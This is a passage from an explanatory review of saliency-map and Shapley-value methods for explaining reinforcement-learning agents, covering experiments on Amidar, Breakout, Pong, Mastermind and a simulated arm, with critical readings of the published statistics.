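Amidar resembles Pac-Man in that the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorise which turn to take at each score. The hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide and therefore followed similar paths from game to game.

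Atrey and colleagues falsified the displayed score in four ways. They recorded the reward and the saliency of the score over the first 1,000 time steps, averaged over 50 samples. All four changes affected the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, each relative to the original game.

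| Displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The main text gives correlations of 0.041 to 0.274 for the object maps, and the appendix adds the other two kinds of map. Even at 0.274, the change in saliency accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the change in reward. The blur maps' correlations are close to zero or slightly negative.

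The main text also says that the object-map correlations were insignificant for all but one of the changes. The appendix shows the opposite, with significant correlations for all but the fixed score (p = 0.20). Both versions are weak evidence because the p-values match a calculation that treats 1,000 time steps as independent observations, when successive steps of a game are closely related. The researchers also kept an agent's reward constant and set the saliency to zero after the agent died, which could produce some correlation by itself.

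Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, because similar maps accompanied very different results. But their experiment also supports the maps on a more basic point. Blur maps can mark a score display as important when it has no influence on any move, but this agent evidently did depend on the score, because falsifying it changed how well the agent played.

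A faithful map could stay the same in this experiment even if the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the agent uses the score to look up its next turn on a memorised route. A false score would send it the wrong way, but hiding the display would disrupt the lookup whether the score was true or false. The display would therefore be equally salient in both cases, and the map would show that the score matters but not which turn it leads the agent to take.

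### Enemies moved closer

In the Amidar saliency maps, enemies near the player looked more salient than distant ones. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. To check, the researchers recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again. A negative correlation in the table means closer enemies were more salient.

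| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, normal play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Moving an enemy had almost no effect on its saliency in the object maps. Even in normal play, the expected pattern was clear only for enemy 4. The reported value of −0.298 for enemy 2 does not fit its p-value of 0.35 and is probably a misprint for −0.030.

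The results for the blur maps were slightly different. In normal play, closer enemies were more salient for all five enemies, and every correlation was highly significant by the reported p-values, although distance explained at most about 10% of the variation in salience. Atrey and colleagues say they found no correlation for these maps, which does not match their own table. When they moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for four of the five. It remained for enemy 1 (p = 0.01), which was salient most often and so had the largest sample. One such result among five tests is weak evidence, and it could arise simply because blurring an enemy right next to the player also blurs part of the player's character.

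The blur maps therefore show most clearly why the researchers moved the enemies. Someone who only watched the agent play would have found a real correlation with distance and might have taken it for a response to distance. The correlation could instead have come from something that varied with distance, such as the part of the board where the agent and the enemy usually met.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool for suggesting hypotheses, not an explanatory one. A researcher who wants an explanation has to combine them with other evidence, preferably experiments.

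### Unfaithful maps and misread maps

When a claim drawn from a saliency map turns out to be false, the map may be wrong or the person may have misread it. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues' method cannot distinguish these two cases. They add that the method takes a lot of human effort, because people have to inspect the maps both to form a hypothesis and to check it.

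The objection applies to the tunnel. The agent may aim at tunnels wherever they are, with the map failing to show this when the tunnel moves. Or the agent may depend on a gap in one particular place, in which case the change in the map was accurate and people were wrong to read the map as showing that the agent aims at tunnels. The reported results fit both explanations because they cover only the saliency, not how the agent responded to the moved tunnel.

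A researcher could separate the two by measuring the tunnel's effect on the agent without using the map. The researcher could use Toybox to fill the tunnel with bricks, which gives another legal screen, and record how much the action probabilities change. The map might mark the tunnel in its original place but not after the move.

| Effect of filling the original tunnel | Effect of filling the moved tunnel | Conclusion |
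|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The map is faithful, and people generalised too far |
| Large | Large | The map misses the moved tunnel |
| Small | Small | The map is wrong to mark the original tunnel |

Filling the tunnel also increases the number of bricks, so a control should add the same number elsewhere. Aiming takes many moves, so researchers should also let the agent play on from both positions and count how often the ball enters the tunnel. They can also separate the two cases by testing agents with a known cue, such as the hint pixels.

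The result for the Amidar enemies is ambiguous in the same way. An agent that follows a memorised route has little reason to track how close the enemies are, so a faithful map would show no effect of distance. The results with the false score make it plausible that the agent follows such a route. A simple test would be to place an enemy directly in the agent's path and check whether the agent turns away.

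These tests need a game whose state the researcher can change. Atrey and colleagues note that when this is impossible, researchers can still make some changes, such as moving the bricks, by editing the pixels. They also warn that repeated changes would not work well for agents with an internal memory, which may remember earlier screens.

### Credit for later results

A saliency map explains one output at one moment, but claims that an agent aims or avoids enemies are about its behaviour over many moves. An input can change the agent's next move without changing how the game ends, or have only a small effect on a move that later leads to a loss.

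Beechey and colleagues, who first presented their Shapley-value method for agents in 2023, therefore separate three questions:

- **Behaviour:** how much does each input feature contribute to the probability of an action?
- **Outcome:** how much does it contribute to the return, the total reward the agent can expect to collect?
- **Prediction:** how much does it contribute to an estimate of that return?

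A saliency map of the critic or of a Q-value explains predictions, because it shows what changes the agent's estimate. According to Beechey and colleagues, earlier uses of Shapley values for agents did not explain outcomes.

To measure outcomes, they hide some features from the agent whenever it is in the state s under study and let it see everything in all other states. With only the features C visible in s, the agent acts according to its average action probabilities over the states that match those features. The value of C is then

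v(C) = expected return from s, with only C visible in s

These values determine each feature's Shapley value.

Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives 10 miles. Both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and turning right takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for reaching the destination. The direction and the distance always receive equal credit in this example, so the table gives one figure for both.

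| Junction | Behaviour (chosen turn) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the car turns but not the return, which is 8 either way. At the second, the return is 9 if the car can see at least one of the features. If it sees neither, it turns at random and the expected return is 4. The two features share the difference of 5 equally, so each gets 2.5. For prediction, the average return over the two junctions is 8.5, so the first sign lowers the estimate by 0.5 and the second raises it by 0.5.

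Because Beechey and colleagues use a conditional fill, distance gets this credit even if the car only ever follows the arrow.

Tic-tac-toe shows the difference between outcome and prediction more clearly. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so every position has the same expected return and no square helps to predict it. All the prediction values are therefore zero, and a map of the state-value would be blank. But when the opponent is about to complete a line, the opponent's two marks have the highest outcome values, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block the line and lose.

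Outcome values reflect later results but attribute them only to the features of one state. If the agent saw something important 10 moves earlier, the current state's values do not show it. To follow a whole episode, a researcher has to calculate separate values for each state.

### The cost of outcome values

The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, and the value of each subset is an average over the possible states. Outcomes take the most computation because every combination of a state and a subset creates a slightly different agent whose expected return must be estimated. A small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, has 256 × 53 = 13,568 combinations.

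*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* presents FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate these values for all states together. In the small Mastermind game, where exact values were available, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. Errors accumulated when one network was trained on another's estimates.

The researchers also applied the method to behaviour in Mastermind games with 24, 30 and 36 features. The largest game had at least 280 billion states. Training took 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the network that handles hidden features and another 0.7 to 0.8 million for the Shapley values, with no clear increase as the games grew. The results show that training settled, but they can't confirm that the explanations were accurate because nobody could calculate exact values for games this large.

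An Atari state has 28,224 numbers, far more than 36 features. Grouping the pixels into patches would reduce the number of features but not the number of states, which mainly determined the amount of computation in the researchers' gridworld tests.

Shapley values also need interpretation. For one board in the largest Mastermind game, the researchers found high values for recent guesses and neutral values for an old guess that had become redundant. They suggest this matches a logical strategy but warn against reading too much into it. They do not report testing this interpretation by changing the old guess and checking whether the agent's next move stayed the same.

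### Following attention through training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines saliency maps with tests of behaviour, much as Atrey and colleagues recommended. The researchers added up the saliency on each object and averaged it over 50 frames. They repeated this throughout training with the same frames, so any change in the result had to come from the agent's weights. They made their main maps with relevance propagation and used gradient and blur maps as checks.

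In Breakout, they compared 10 agents for each of four learning algorithms. Early in training, saliency shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle in all the agents, before their scores improved noticeably. Later, the bricks' share of saliency rose to about 60% for DQN and for QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a range of possible returns, but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO.

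This suggested that the DQN and QR-DQN agents would play worse if the bricks looked different. The researchers recoloured the bricks and, as a control, recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which changed a similar number of pixels. With recoloured bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. The control had no measurable effect on any agent. The game score alone would not have revealed this weakness, because QR-DQN normally scored about as well as A2C and PPO.

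To look for a cause, the researchers varied the size of the replay buffer, which stores the past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from repeatedly. Increasing the buffer from 100 steps to a million raised the bricks' share of the saliency from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN and each setting had only three agents. Changing the training moved the maps and the behaviour in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than a single map and a single test.

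The result also fits Helmboldt's experiment with a missing strip of bricks. Neither result shows whether the agents use the wall as a reference point or any unfamiliar change to it disrupts their play.

The blur maps agree about the bricks, but this is limited support because the researchers measured changes in the network's last hidden layer instead of its output. The maps can show that the bricks strongly affect the network's internal representation of the screen, but not that this effect changes which action it selects.

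In a modified game of Pong, the researchers added a second ball and rewarded only some agents for returning it. They then gave 20 trained agents of each kind 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change which ball was more salient. Much of this was predictable from the rewards alone. The more informative finding is that the maps still showed some saliency on the second ball for agents that got no reward for it, and these agents sometimes went after it.

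The last case used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles that had to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a screen. The agents relied more on proprioception, the sense of the arm's own position and movement, than on vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. The buttons had significantly more weight in the new agents' maps (p = 0.009, with 10 agents in each group). Gradient maps showed an inconclusive difference in the same direction.

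The new agents also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so the experiment compared agents that had mastered their task with agents that had not. A more direct test would have been to move the buttons for the original agents and see whether they reached for the old positions.
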